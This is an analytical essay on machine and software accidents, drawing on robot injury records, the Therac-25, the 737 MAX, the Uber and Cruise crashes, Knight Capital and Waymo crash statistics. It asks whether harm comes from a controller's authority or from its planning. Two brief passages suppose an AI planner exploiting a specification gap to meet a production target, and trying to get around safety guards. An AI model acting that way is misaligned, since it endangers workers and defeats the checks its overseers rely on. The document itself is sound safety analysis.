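|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | US deaths, 1992–2017 | 41 | 34 (83%) | 7 (17%) |
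| Sanders and colleagues | US severe injury accidents, 2015–2022 | 77 | 54 (70%) | 23 (30%) |
| Suresh and colleagues | Ohio claims, 2001–2020 | 1,076 | 937 (87%) | 64 (6%) |

In the remaining 7% of Ohio claims, the reviewers could not tell whether the robot was mobile. The share of mobile robots is largest in the most recent record, perhaps because they have become more common, but the three records count such different things that the comparison is weak evidence of a trend.

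About 85% of the Ohio claims involved medical care only, with at most a week off work. The median claim cost $532 and the average $7,718. Six claims, for people who could never work again, made up 49% of the total cost of $8.3 million. A count of injuries is a poor measure of harm because a cut finger and a lifelong disability each count as one.

The robot had no power in 202 of the claims (19%), so it could not have been carrying out a command, although an unpowered arm can still fall on someone. Strains and overexertion, for example from lifting robot parts or loading a machine, made up a fifth of all claims, and slips, trips and falls made up another tenth. Many injuries recorded as robot-related therefore have little to do with either actuation or planning, and an analyst comparing the two should exclude them first.

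### Faults in the specification

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) examined the project stage at which control systems go wrong. Its guide *Out of control*, first published in 1995, analysed 34 incidents, and the second edition (2003) kept the same analysis. Not all of the incidents were robot accidents. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004) lists fatal crushing, amputation, gas releases, an acid spill and a listing drilling rig among them. The counts below are calculated from Brazendale's *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector* (1995), which gives the share of incidents by the phase in which the primary cause arose.

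| Phase in which the primary cause arose | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 15 | 44.1% |
| Changes after commissioning | 7 | 20.6% |
| Design and implementation | 5 | 14.7% |
| Operation and maintenance | 5 | 14.7% |
| Installation and commissioning | 2 | 5.9% |

A specification sets out what a control system has to do, including which conditions call for a safety action and which state counts as safe. Brazendale, who worked at HSE, gives two reasons specifications were inadequate. In some cases nobody had analysed the equipment's hazards thoroughly enough. In others nobody had worked out how a critical failure of the control system itself would affect the requirements.

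The specification for a warehouse arm might require the power to go off when the gate opens and come back on when it closes. If a worker walks in and the gate swings shut, the arm starts to move. The motor and the program both work as intended, and the program does no planning, since it only checks whether the gate is open. The fault lies with the people who wrote the requirement and did not consider that someone might be inside the closed cell. The system would still pass a test against the specification. The software that shut off the Mars Polar Lander's engines had the same kind of fault.

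Some other incidents are equally hard to blame on the actuator or on planning. Brazendale describes a chemical plant where a gas valve opened without a command from the program or an operator. An installer had left out one electrical connection, so a circuit card responded to messages meant for another. The fault had been there for six years before a particular combination of plant conditions exposed it. Changes after commissioning can be as simple as running a production line faster, and Steve Shaw, an HSE inspector, points out in Operations Engineer's *Safety first* that a faster machine may take longer to stop.

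Specification, design and installation account for 22 of the 34 incidents, so nearly two thirds of the failures originated before the equipment went into service. Brazendale warns that the sample is too small for statistical significance, though studies of software faults also trace most errors to the specification. HSE also chose the incidents for a guide to control-system failure, so the proportions do not apply to machine accidents in general, many of which happen while the control system is working as designed.

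A gap in a specification is like the badly worded wish in Wiener's folk tales, and a more capable planner could make it more or less dangerous. The planner might notice the worker inside the closed cell and wait. Given a production target, it might also exploit a gap that a fixed program would never reach. HSE completed its analysis decades before foundation models began to control machinery, so the incidents provide no evidence about which effect is larger.

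### Lethal machines that could hardly plan

The robot that killed the die-cast operator repeated the same 27 steps every minute, with no goal beyond the next position and no information about the man it was crushing. This case and the deaths that Layne counted, most of which appeared to involve traditional industrial robots, show that a machine can kill with almost no ability to plan. It needs enough force, a person within reach and a controller that does not detect the person or does not respond.

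Cutting a machine's power is an effective safeguard whatever kind of controller it has. Shaw reports on an HSE study of around 100 serious incidents with plant and machinery, of which 75% were within the employer's control. Isolating the machine from its energy supply could have prevented 30% of those, or about 22.5% of the total. In one case, an engineer climbed into a machine that seemed to have stopped but had only paused in its automatic cycle. If the machine had been isolated, it could not have resumed its cycle, whatever its program was set to do next.

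In the notation used earlier for the industrial plant, these records contain many accidents that belong to H(fixed, wide), the loss from a fixed program with wide authority, and almost none that belong to H(AI, wide). They therefore do not show that planning adds little to the danger. People who locate the danger in intelligence can accept every death in Layne's count, since they never claimed that simple machines are harmless. The records do count against the stronger view that a machine is safe as long as it isn't intelligent.

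Better sensing and planning would probably have prevented some of these deaths, provided employers did not take down the fences in response. The 1984 robot, for example, kept pressing because its controller was too crude to recognise an obstruction. The deaths therefore do not show that simpler controllers are safer.

### Exposure, controllers and humanoid robots

It is hard to judge risk from a death count without a measure of exposure, such as the hours people spend within a robot's reach. Layne found 19 deaths in the first half of the period and 22 in the second, while yearly installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. The risk per robot may well have fallen substantially. But the death count covers only the United States, and installations don't measure exposure directly, since a fenced robot exposes hardly anyone while its gate is closed.

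The finding about maintenance has the same weakness. Suppose that maintenance took up 2% of the hours people spent near robots. With 24 deaths in those hours and 17 in the rest, an hour of maintenance would have been about 69 times as deadly as any other hour:

(24 / 0.02) / (17 / 0.98) ≈ 69

If maintenance took up 20% of the hours, the ratio would be about 6. Layne's data do not include hours, so the deaths are compatible with either figure.

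Accident rates are scarce. Sanderson and colleagues cite a Swedish estimate of one accident for every 40 robots in 1977, but this does not account for hours of exposure. Suresh and colleagues found that yearly claims in Ohio fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020 and suggest that new safety standards may have helped. That is plausible, but they could not calculate rates because they lacked reliable employee counts. Most very large employers in Ohio insure themselves and do not appear in the data, so the number of claims could also fall if more manufacturers began insuring themselves. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) indicates the scale of robot use, but the number of people who work near robots cannot be inferred from the number of robots.

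None of these records codes what the controller could do, which is their most serious gap on the question of planning. Suresh and colleagues classed 76% of the Ohio claims as "collaborative" and 3% as "autonomous/automatic", but these categories don't measure machine intelligence. "Collaborative" describes the application, such as assembly or welding, and can include a robot running a fixed program. "Autonomous/automatic" includes an automated guided vehicle whose wheel ran over a worker's hand. *Identifying human-robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes*, a network analysis of 303 accident reports, sorts accidents into seven types, including unexpected activation, faulty commands, and sensor and communication errors. This comes closer, but a faulty command can come from a person, a fixed program or an AI model.

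Humanoid robots, many of which use AI models to plan their actions, could eventually fill part of this gap. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that shipments quadrupled in 2026 but that most of the machines are still in laboratories and showrooms. In September 2026, Agility Robotics unveiled a humanoid designed to work safely close to people, which *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026) called a milestone for the industry. There is no known public register of injuries from humanoids, and so few work beside people that a lack of recorded injuries would be weak evidence of their safety.

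General injury statistics will not easily make up for this. The Bureau of Labor Statistics adopted a new coding system for injuries from 2023 onwards, so newer figures are not directly comparable with those Layne used. Suresh and colleagues recommend a reporting system for robot injuries and suggest that reports include the robot's model number, which would identify the arm, its motors and its top speed. But the manufacturer can replace the AI model in control with a software update, so the model number would not identify it. Reports would also need the software version and the limits in force when the accident happened.

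## Accident investigations in which software or its authority changed

Injury records seldom describe what a robot's controller was doing, but accident investigators often reconstruct what the software did, step by step, from program code, flight recorders and trading logs. In a few cases, someone had changed the software, its authority or a guard while much else stayed the same, so the accident resembles an unplanned experiment.

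Such a case can support the claim that the harm would not have happened without a particular condition. It can't establish that this was the only such condition, because any one of several changes may have been enough to prevent the accident, as in the earlier example of the faulty planner.

### One error in two radiation machines

The most closely matched cases are two cancer-treatment machines, the Therac-20 and the Therac-25. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) developed the Therac-20 with a French company, CGR, and the Therac-25 alone. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the machines' history from lawsuits and government files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

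Both machines produce a beam of electrons. For shallow tissue, the Therac-25 uses magnets to spread the beam to a safe concentration. For deeper tissue, it fires the beam at a target to produce X-rays, which a cone-shaped filter evens out. The filter absorbs so much radiation that X-ray treatment needs about 100 times the beam current of electron treatment. A turntable moves the right equipment into the beam's path. The main hazard is that the machine fires the beam at the current used for X-rays with the wrong equipment in place.

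On the Therac-20, the computer added convenience to a machine that could work without it. Independent circuits monitored the beam, and mechanical interlocks blocked unsafe set-ups. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer, decided not to duplicate all of these devices and relied on software for much of their work. Some of that software came from the earlier machines, including an error that unfolded as follows:

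1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, filled in the rest of the prescription and moved the cursor to the bottom of the screen. The program recorded that data entry was complete.
2. One routine looked up the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the magnets that bend the beam, which took about eight seconds.
3. The operator noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" for electrons and returned to the bottom of the screen before the eight seconds had passed.
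4. The routine that set the magnets was supposed to watch for such changes. But it cleared the marker that told it to do so after the first of several short delays, so it missed the correction.
5. A separate routine did register the correction and positioned the turntable for electrons.
6. Nothing in the software compared the turntable's position with the beam settings, and the screen displayed "beam ready".

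On the Therac-25, the operator could turn on a beam at X-ray strength with the electron equipment in place. This happened twice in Tyler, Texas, in the spring of 1986. The first patient was prescribed 180 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in under a second over an area about a centimetre across. The beam overwhelmed the chambers that measured the dose, so the display showed only 6 of 202 units delivered. The operator, who was used to harmless stoppages, pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again. The first patient died five months later, and the second died three weeks after his treatment.

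The same software error occurred on the Therac-20, where it blew fuses and protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation centre in Chicago, had noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped as often as three times a week whenever new students began to use the machine. After hearing about the Tyler accidents, he experimented with the students' unusual ways of editing prescriptions and found that certain sequences triggered the error.

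The Therac-25 also differed from the Therac-20 in being more powerful and using a new type of accelerator. But Borger reproduced the software error on the Therac-20 and the physicist at Tyler reproduced it on the Therac-25, so the comparison does not depend on guesses about what the software did. The error led to a fatal dose on the Therac-25 but only a nuisance on the Therac-20, because the Therac-20 had a hardware guard that contained no intelligence.

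This comparison directly covers only two of the six massive overdoses that Therac-25 machines gave between June 1985 and January 1987. The last, at Yakima in Washington State, had another cause. The program was supposed to check the turntable whenever a certain variable was not zero. Each time it ran the set-up routine, it added one to the variable instead of setting it to a fixed value. The variable could not hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press "set" at that moment, while the turntable was in a position meant only for aiming a light. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. The Therac-25's turntable check was part of the controller and failed with it. Leveson and Turner could not establish which software errors, if any, caused the three earliest overdoses.

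AECL eventually added a hardware circuit that shuts off the beam after a single excessive pulse, and hardware checks on the turntable. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration wrote that the agency could not be sure all the software problems had been found, but was confident the new safety features would prevent catastrophic results.

The Therac-20's guard had been stopping the beam ever since the Chicago centre acquired the machine, but nobody traced the blown fuses to the software until people had died elsewhere. Meanwhile, AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 left out programming errors, partly on the grounds that use in the field had reduced them, and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion. If nobody records why a guard acted, faulty software can look reliable, which makes the guard look unnecessary.

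### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's software gained authority during development. Boeing fitted the aircraft with larger engines, which affected its handling when the nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one of them on any flight.

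KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee, covers the first of the two crashes. MCAS could originally move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees per activation. In March 2016, after flight tests, Boeing raised this limit to 2.5 degrees at low speeds, out of a possible 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction. If the pilots used their trim switches, which also move the stabilizer, MCAS reset and could act again five seconds later. Without pilot correction, two activations at the new limit could move the stabilizer to its full nose-down position, compared with seven at the old limit.

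On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column interrupts any automatic nose-down command. MCAS has to push the nose down while the pilot is pulling back, so Boeing disabled this safeguard whenever MCAS was active.

Boeing's hazard assessment did not keep up with these changes. It rated an unwanted activation as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and did not require a detailed analysis of possible failures. Simulator tests of unwanted activation covered movements of up to 0.6 degrees at high speed, but never the full 2.5 degrees or repeated activations. According to KNKT, a "hazardous" rating would have required sensors with less than a one-in-10-million chance of failing, which generally means using two.

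Two consecutive flights of one aircraft come close to an experiment, because both had the same faulty sensor but only the first crew cut power to the stabilizer's motor. On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew took off from Bali with a newly installed sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. After 12 activations, and 3 minutes and 40 seconds, the captain cut power to the motor. When he later restored it, the nose-down commands returned almost immediately, so he cut the power again and flew to Jakarta. The next morning, another crew took off in the same aircraft. The captain countered MCAS repeatedly, then handed control to the first officer, who did not correct the stabilizer enough. The force needed on the control column reached 103 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

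The controller and its fault were the same on both flights, but only the first crew removed MCAS's authority. The crews also differed in other ways. The first had an extra pilot in the cockpit, who warned the captain that the aircraft was diving.

The second crash, of an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, shows that cutting the power does not always help. According to the preliminary findings that KNKT summarises, this crew also used the cutout switches but then could not move the stabilizer by hand. All 157 people on board died. Taking authority away from a controller leaves the effects of its earlier actions in place, and the crew may lack the time or strength to reverse them.

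Boeing recorded 26 flights of older 737s without MCAS between 2001 and 2018 on which the stick shaker, a device that warns of a stall, activated. Most such warnings came from failures of the same type of sensor. On 25 of those flights the crew turned back, diverted or continued to their destination, and the outcome of the other is unclear. The list leaves out the Lion Air crash, where the stick shaker also activated, so it is not a complete record of accidents. But it suggests that crews can usually manage a false reading when it can't move the stabilizer.

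Having MCAS compare the two sensors and stop when they disagreed would probably have prevented both crashes, because only the left sensor was badly wrong in each. KNKT concluded that MCAS should have had a fail-safe design and a redundant system. A limit on the total movement might also have worked. Returning to 0.6 degrees per activation would have given the pilots more time but would not have stopped MCAS from activating repeatedly.

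Other changes might have saved the aircraft even if MCAS had stayed the same. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. An alert that the two sensors disagreed worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which about a fifth of airlines had chosen. According to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019), KNKT also blamed Lion Air's maintenance, its pilots and a Florida company that supplied a component. Courthouse News reported that certification engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told the US Transportation Department's inspector general that they had not known about the revision to MCAS. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by Democratic staff, rejected a single failure as the explanation and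 criticised Boeing's assumptions, its lack of transparency and the FAA's oversight.

MCAS did no planning and responded to a few measurements in a fixed way. Like the deaths from industrial robots, the crashes show that a very simple controller can be lethal. But better control would have helped, since a function that used the second sensor could have detected that something was wrong.

### Two driverless cars

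The controllers in the next two cases were much more complex. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo, and Uber's computer controlled its steering, accelerator and brakes while a safety operator sat behind the wheel.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that Uber's system had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it did not recognize that she was crossing the road. It predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting to such an emergency, because false alarms could make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The car was still travelling at nearly 40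 miles an hour when it hit her.

Volvo had fitted the car with its own emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's computer was driving, to keep the two systems from interfering with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. These are simulations by the system's maker, so they are weaker evidence than Borger's test on a real machine, but they suggest that a simple guard might have saved her even though a more complex controller failed.

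Better control might also have saved the pedestrian. Uber revised its software after the crash, and in a simulation the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. An attentive operator might also have stopped in time. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone.

The Tempe crash also shows that narrower authority is not always safer. Uber restricted how quickly and how hard its computer could brake in an emergency. This reduced the risk of a needless stop and a rear-end collision, but it also limited the brakes, the actuator most likely to prevent a death. A rule that limits a controller's authority should distinguish between commands that add energy and commands that remove it. This distinction is imperfect, because stopping can be dangerous on a motorway or a railway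 crossing.

In October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, published these findings in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering company Exponent.

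Pulling over after a minor crash is usually sensible, since a stationary car can block traffic or cause another collision. In this accident, the ability to pull over made the outcome worse. The car's software was no longer tracking the person it had hit, so the car dragged them as it pulled over, which a car that could only stop would not have done. Cruise recalled its 950 cars and updated the software to keep them stationary after similar collisions. A guard that cut power to the wheels after any contact with a pedestrian could have done the same, but it would have needed a reliable way to detect the contact.

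### Knight Capital's trading program

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, suffered a very large loss from software that controlled no machinery. The US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated, and its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the loss to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

Knight's SMARS program divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight retired Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that was meant to replace Power Peg and used the same on-off setting. A technician forgot to copy it to one of the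 eight servers.

When trading opened on 1 August 2012, seven of Knight's servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth, the same setting activated Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete. While processing 212 customer orders, it sent millions of orders to the market. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks and acquired positions worth about $6.65 billion, with roughly $3.5 billion in purchases and $3.15 billion in short sales (sales of shares it did not own). Knight lost more than $460 million.

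Knight's eight servers form a matched comparison of controllers because they had the same access to the market but did not all run the same code. Only the server with the old code malfunctioned. Knight's staff then unintentionally repeated the test. Trying to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, and the old code on those servers began to send excess orders too. The old code lacked a counter, and neither version did much planning, so the difference should not be attributed to intelligence.

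The loss was so large because nothing limited the program's authority. The unwanted trades accumulated in an account to which Knight had assigned a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. At the average rate that morning, Knight was adding nearly $2.5 million to its positions every second:

$6.65 billion / 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.46 million per second

An enforced limit would therefore have stopped the program almost immediately. But the account held positions from several sources, so Knight might have needed a higher limit to avoid interrupting normal business. If the loss grew at a steady rate, even a limit that took a minute to act would have reduced it to around $10 million.

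The SEC identified several other measures that could have prevented the loss. A second technician could have checked the installation, staff could have acted on 97 automatic emails sent before the market opened that mentioned an error with Power Peg, and Knight could have tested the old code in 2005. These measures would have addressed this particular fault, but a limit on the firm's total position would also have contained other kinds. Knight had already had a warning from another kind of fault in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because a system used test data in live trading. It fixed that system without considering whether others could make similar errors. In 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

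### Comparing the cases

| Case | Controller | Authority | Missing guard | Earlier warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, 1985–87 | Fixed program | A beam about 100 times stronger than electron treatment needs | A circuit that stops an excessive beam | A consultant and Canadian officials asked for an independent turntable check in 1985 |
| 737 MAX, 2018–19 | One fixed function that read one sensor | Up to 2.5 degrees of stabilizer movement at a time, repeatedly | A comparison of both sensors, or a limit on total movement | Boeing discussed repeated activation but considered it no worse than a single one |
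| Uber, 2018 | Complex perception and prediction, with fixed rules for braking | Steering, accelerator and brakes | Volvo's emergency braking | Volvo had installed the guard |
| Cruise, 2023 | Complex perception and planning | Steering, accelerator and brakes, with no one in the car | A device that stops the wheels after hitting a person | None known |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Fixed order-routing program | Trades in the firm's name with no enforced total | An automatic limit on positions | An SEC rule already required one |

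Of the three simplest controllers, two caused the most deaths and the third lost the most money. Five cases are too few to show a trend, and the death tolls are hard to compare because an airliner carries far more people than a car. The harm depended mainly on what the controller could move or spend and how long it continued before somebody stopped it.

In three of the cases, engineers had removed or disabled a guard to accommodate new software. AECL left out hardware interlocks, Boeing suspended the control column's ability to interrupt automatic trim, and Uber turned off Volvo's automatic emergency braking. The controller and its authority changed together, as they do when owners give the best planners the most access. None of these controllers could have removed a guard by itself, so the cases offer no evidence about how well guards would work against a planner that tried to get around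 them.

### Selection bias and hindsight

When a guard prevents an accident, there is often nothing to investigate, so a collection of accident reports will include many cases of missing guards even if guards make little difference. The cancer centre at Tyler treated more than 500 patients with its Therac-25 over two years before the machine gave its first overdose there. Someone who studied only those two years might have concluded that the machine didn't need interlocks.

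Comparisons with cases in which no accident happened are more informative than the accidents alone. The Therac-20, the seven working servers at Knight, the first Lion Air flight and, less directly, the older 737s provide such comparisons. The Uber case has only simulations. Cruise has no real comparison, because no similar car is known to have hit a pedestrian in the same way and remained still. None of the cases gives a rate, such as the number of overdoses an interlock would prevent per thousand treatments.

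Almost any accident looks preventable in hindsight, and a convincing explanation of its cause can be wrong. After the second Therac-25 overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL suspected a faulty switch on the turntable but could not reproduce the fault. It redesigned the switch arrangement and claimed that safety had improved by a factor of at least 100,000. The machine in Yakima was modified in early September 1985 and overdosed a patient that December.

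One way to reduce hindsight bias is to ask whether anyone had recommended the missing guard before the accident. The consultant who investigated the Hamilton overdose recommended an independent check of the turntable's position in September 1985, before four of the six overdoses. Canada's radiation protection bureau asked AECL for the same check that November, but AECL did not install it. The check would probably have prevented the last overdose, at Yakima, when the turntable was in the wrong position. It might not have prevented the two deaths at Tyler, because the turntable there was in the correct position for electrons and the beam was too strong. A clinic in Vancouver had added a different guard to its machine, which checked the electron gun's current. When users discussed that guard after the Tyler accidents, AECL called it redundant.

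Knight's case does better on this test because the SEC had adopted its market access rule in November 2010, which required automatic controls to block orders above a preset limit. Uber's case also passes, since the guard was already in the car. Boeing's case is less clear because its engineers and test pilots considered the possibility of repeated activation but assumed that pilots would correct the stabilizer each time. The argument for a guard is weakest for Cruise, where the need to keep the car stationary seems obvious mainly in hindsight.

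## Safety statistics from driverless cars and robotic warehouses

Operators of driverless taxis can count the miles their cars drive, a measure of exposure that injury records and accident investigations lack. A car of a given mass and speed hits equally hard whether software or a person drives it, so comparing their crash rates comes close to changing the controller while keeping the actuators fixed. Warehouses and factories that install robots offer roughly the reverse comparison, because the machinery changes while people keep working beside it.

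Driverless and human-driven cars are not exactly matched, because the driver, whether human or software, chooses the speed. The robotaxi company Waymo designs its software to follow the speed limit, but a person driving the same car can go faster. Part of any difference in harm therefore comes from the software using less of the speed the car is capable of.

### Waymo and human drivers

The most careful independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. It starts from the crash reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required from operators of automated vehicles since 2021. Until mid-2025, operators had to report even light bumps that few drivers would mention to the police.

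The researchers merged 1,692 reports into 977 separate incidents. They then dropped those that happened off public roads, had a person driving, or involved no real crash. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police, and answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159. Waymo cars with no driver accounted for 64 of these.

Waymo's driverless cars drove about 50 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024 and had 1.28 crashes per million miles. People driving 222 billion miles in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Both figures exclude freeways. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of crashes with a nonfatal injury was 81% lower (68% to 89%).

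In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo cars rear-ended the other vehicle only twice, a rate 91% below that of human-driven cars. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo cars 13 times, 40% below the rate for human-driven cars, though chance could explain that difference. One would expect this pattern after replacing the controller in one of the two cars.

Waymo publishes figures for a longer period, covering 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026 on surface streets in five areas. The method comes from Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. The table compares Waymo's injury crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

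| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Across all crash types, Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than expected, a reduction of 82%, which implies about 183 crashes instead of 1,024. The 95% range for the reduction is roughly 79% to 85%. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the figures imply about 3 instead of 58, with a 95% range of 85% to 99% for the reduction. These ranges allow for chance in Waymo's count but treat the human benchmark as exact, although the benchmark is less certain than the count.

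### How much depends on the benchmark

The two comparisons use very different crash rates for human drivers in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for crashes not reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human figure by nearly half. Waymo also gives most weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and dense districts tend to have higher crash rates. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, which includes Oakland, and did not correct for unreported crashes.

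Combining the least favourable figures gives a rough check on Waymo's benchmark. Waymo's own count for San Francisco is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 47% below the lower human figure. The periods don't match, but the comparison suggests that the choice of benchmark affects the size of Waymo's advantage much more than whether there is one.

Roads and conditions are harder to adjust for. Nearly half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the human ones, although police had not recorded the limit for almost a quarter of the human crashes. Nobody publishes human mileage by speed limit or time of day for these areas, so Teoh and colleagues could not adjust for either. Snow affects the comparison less, because Waymo's five areas get little of it and the human benchmark comes from the same places. But the results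 cannot be applied to northern winters, or to roads that Waymo has not mapped, since its cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026).

Injury figures for driverless cars are also lower partly because many of the cars are empty. About half of the driverless Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimated the effect from federal reports on all operators. Someone was injured in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes and 66% of comparable human ones, but the driverless figure rises to 44% for cars with passengers. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap.

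Empty cars cannot account for most of the gap in crash rates between Waymo and human drivers. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's rate of crashes in which any airbag deployed is 82% below the human benchmark, the same reduction as for injuries.

The controller also relies on people at times. When a Waymo car encounters a confusing scene, it can send a remote worker a request for more information. The statistics therefore compare human drivers with software that has some human help, and they do not show how the software would perform alone.

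Fatal crashes are too rare to establish whether Waymo's cars have fewer of them than human drivers do. Human drivers in the IIHS data had about 2.2 fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles. At that rate Waymo's 50 million miles would have produced about one, so it is unsurprising that the study found none. Over 271 million miles the same rate would produce about six, and even a count of two could differ from six by chance. Waymo does not report deaths as a separate category because it says it has driven too few miles.

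### Insurance claims and other operators

Waymo's cars are newer than average, and newer cars have better brakes and driver assistance. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo addressed this in a study of liability claims, which people make when they hold the other party responsible for damage or injury, whether or not anyone called the police. Musselwhite (2024), in *Waymo shows 90% fewer claims than advanced human-driven vehicles*, reports nine property-damage claims in 25.3 million Waymo miles. The human baseline drew on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles.

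*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes Waymo's results as 88% lower property-damage claims and 92% lower bodily-injury claims than for human drivers in general. Because there were only nine property-damage claims, random variation alone means the true reduction in those claims could be anywhere from about 77% to 95%. Compared with human-driven cars from 2018 to 2021 that have features such as automatic emergency braking, Waymo (2024) reports reductions of 86% for property damage and 90% for bodily injury.

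These figures also give an estimate of how much newer cars reduce claims. If Waymo's rate of property-damage claims is 12% of the rate for all cars and 14% of the rate for recent cars, then the rate for recent cars is about 86% of the rate for all cars (12 / 14). For bodily injury, it is 80% (8 / 10). A newer car with a human driver therefore has roughly 15% to 20% fewer claims, and changing the driver removes most of the remaining claims. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that the insurers' association NAMIC wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of claims before insurers price automated miles differently.

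All of these rates are for one company. Other operators don't publish comparable mileage, so IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes their crash rates as impossible to know. The federal reports include 41 police-reportable crashes of driverless cars from Cruise, whose car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, but the number is hard to interpret without mileage.

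Jang avoided the problem by comparing types of crash instead of rates. The federal files contain 2,450 usable incidents up to August 2026, and 828 of them fall in the years for which national data on human crashes exist. The share of crashes that involved a single vehicle was 19% to 56% as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on which crashes Jang counted as reportable. The share in which one car turned across another's path was 23% to 46% as large. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them, while the two are equally common among human drivers.

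The rear-end pattern persisted when Jang left Waymo out, although the estimate became very imprecise. A language model sorted the crashes by type, and its labels matched the coded federal data 74% of the time, but the rear-end result used the coded data directly. These results don't show that other operators crash less often than people, because a company could have a low share of single-vehicle crashes if it had many crashes of other kinds.

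### One fault in every car

Human drivers make their mistakes more or less separately, whereas every car in a fleet can have the same fault. In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis after several drove into closed freeway construction zones in San Francisco and Phoenix. NHTSA said all the recalled vehicles had the fault, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* adds that the cars had passed signs announcing the ramp closures.

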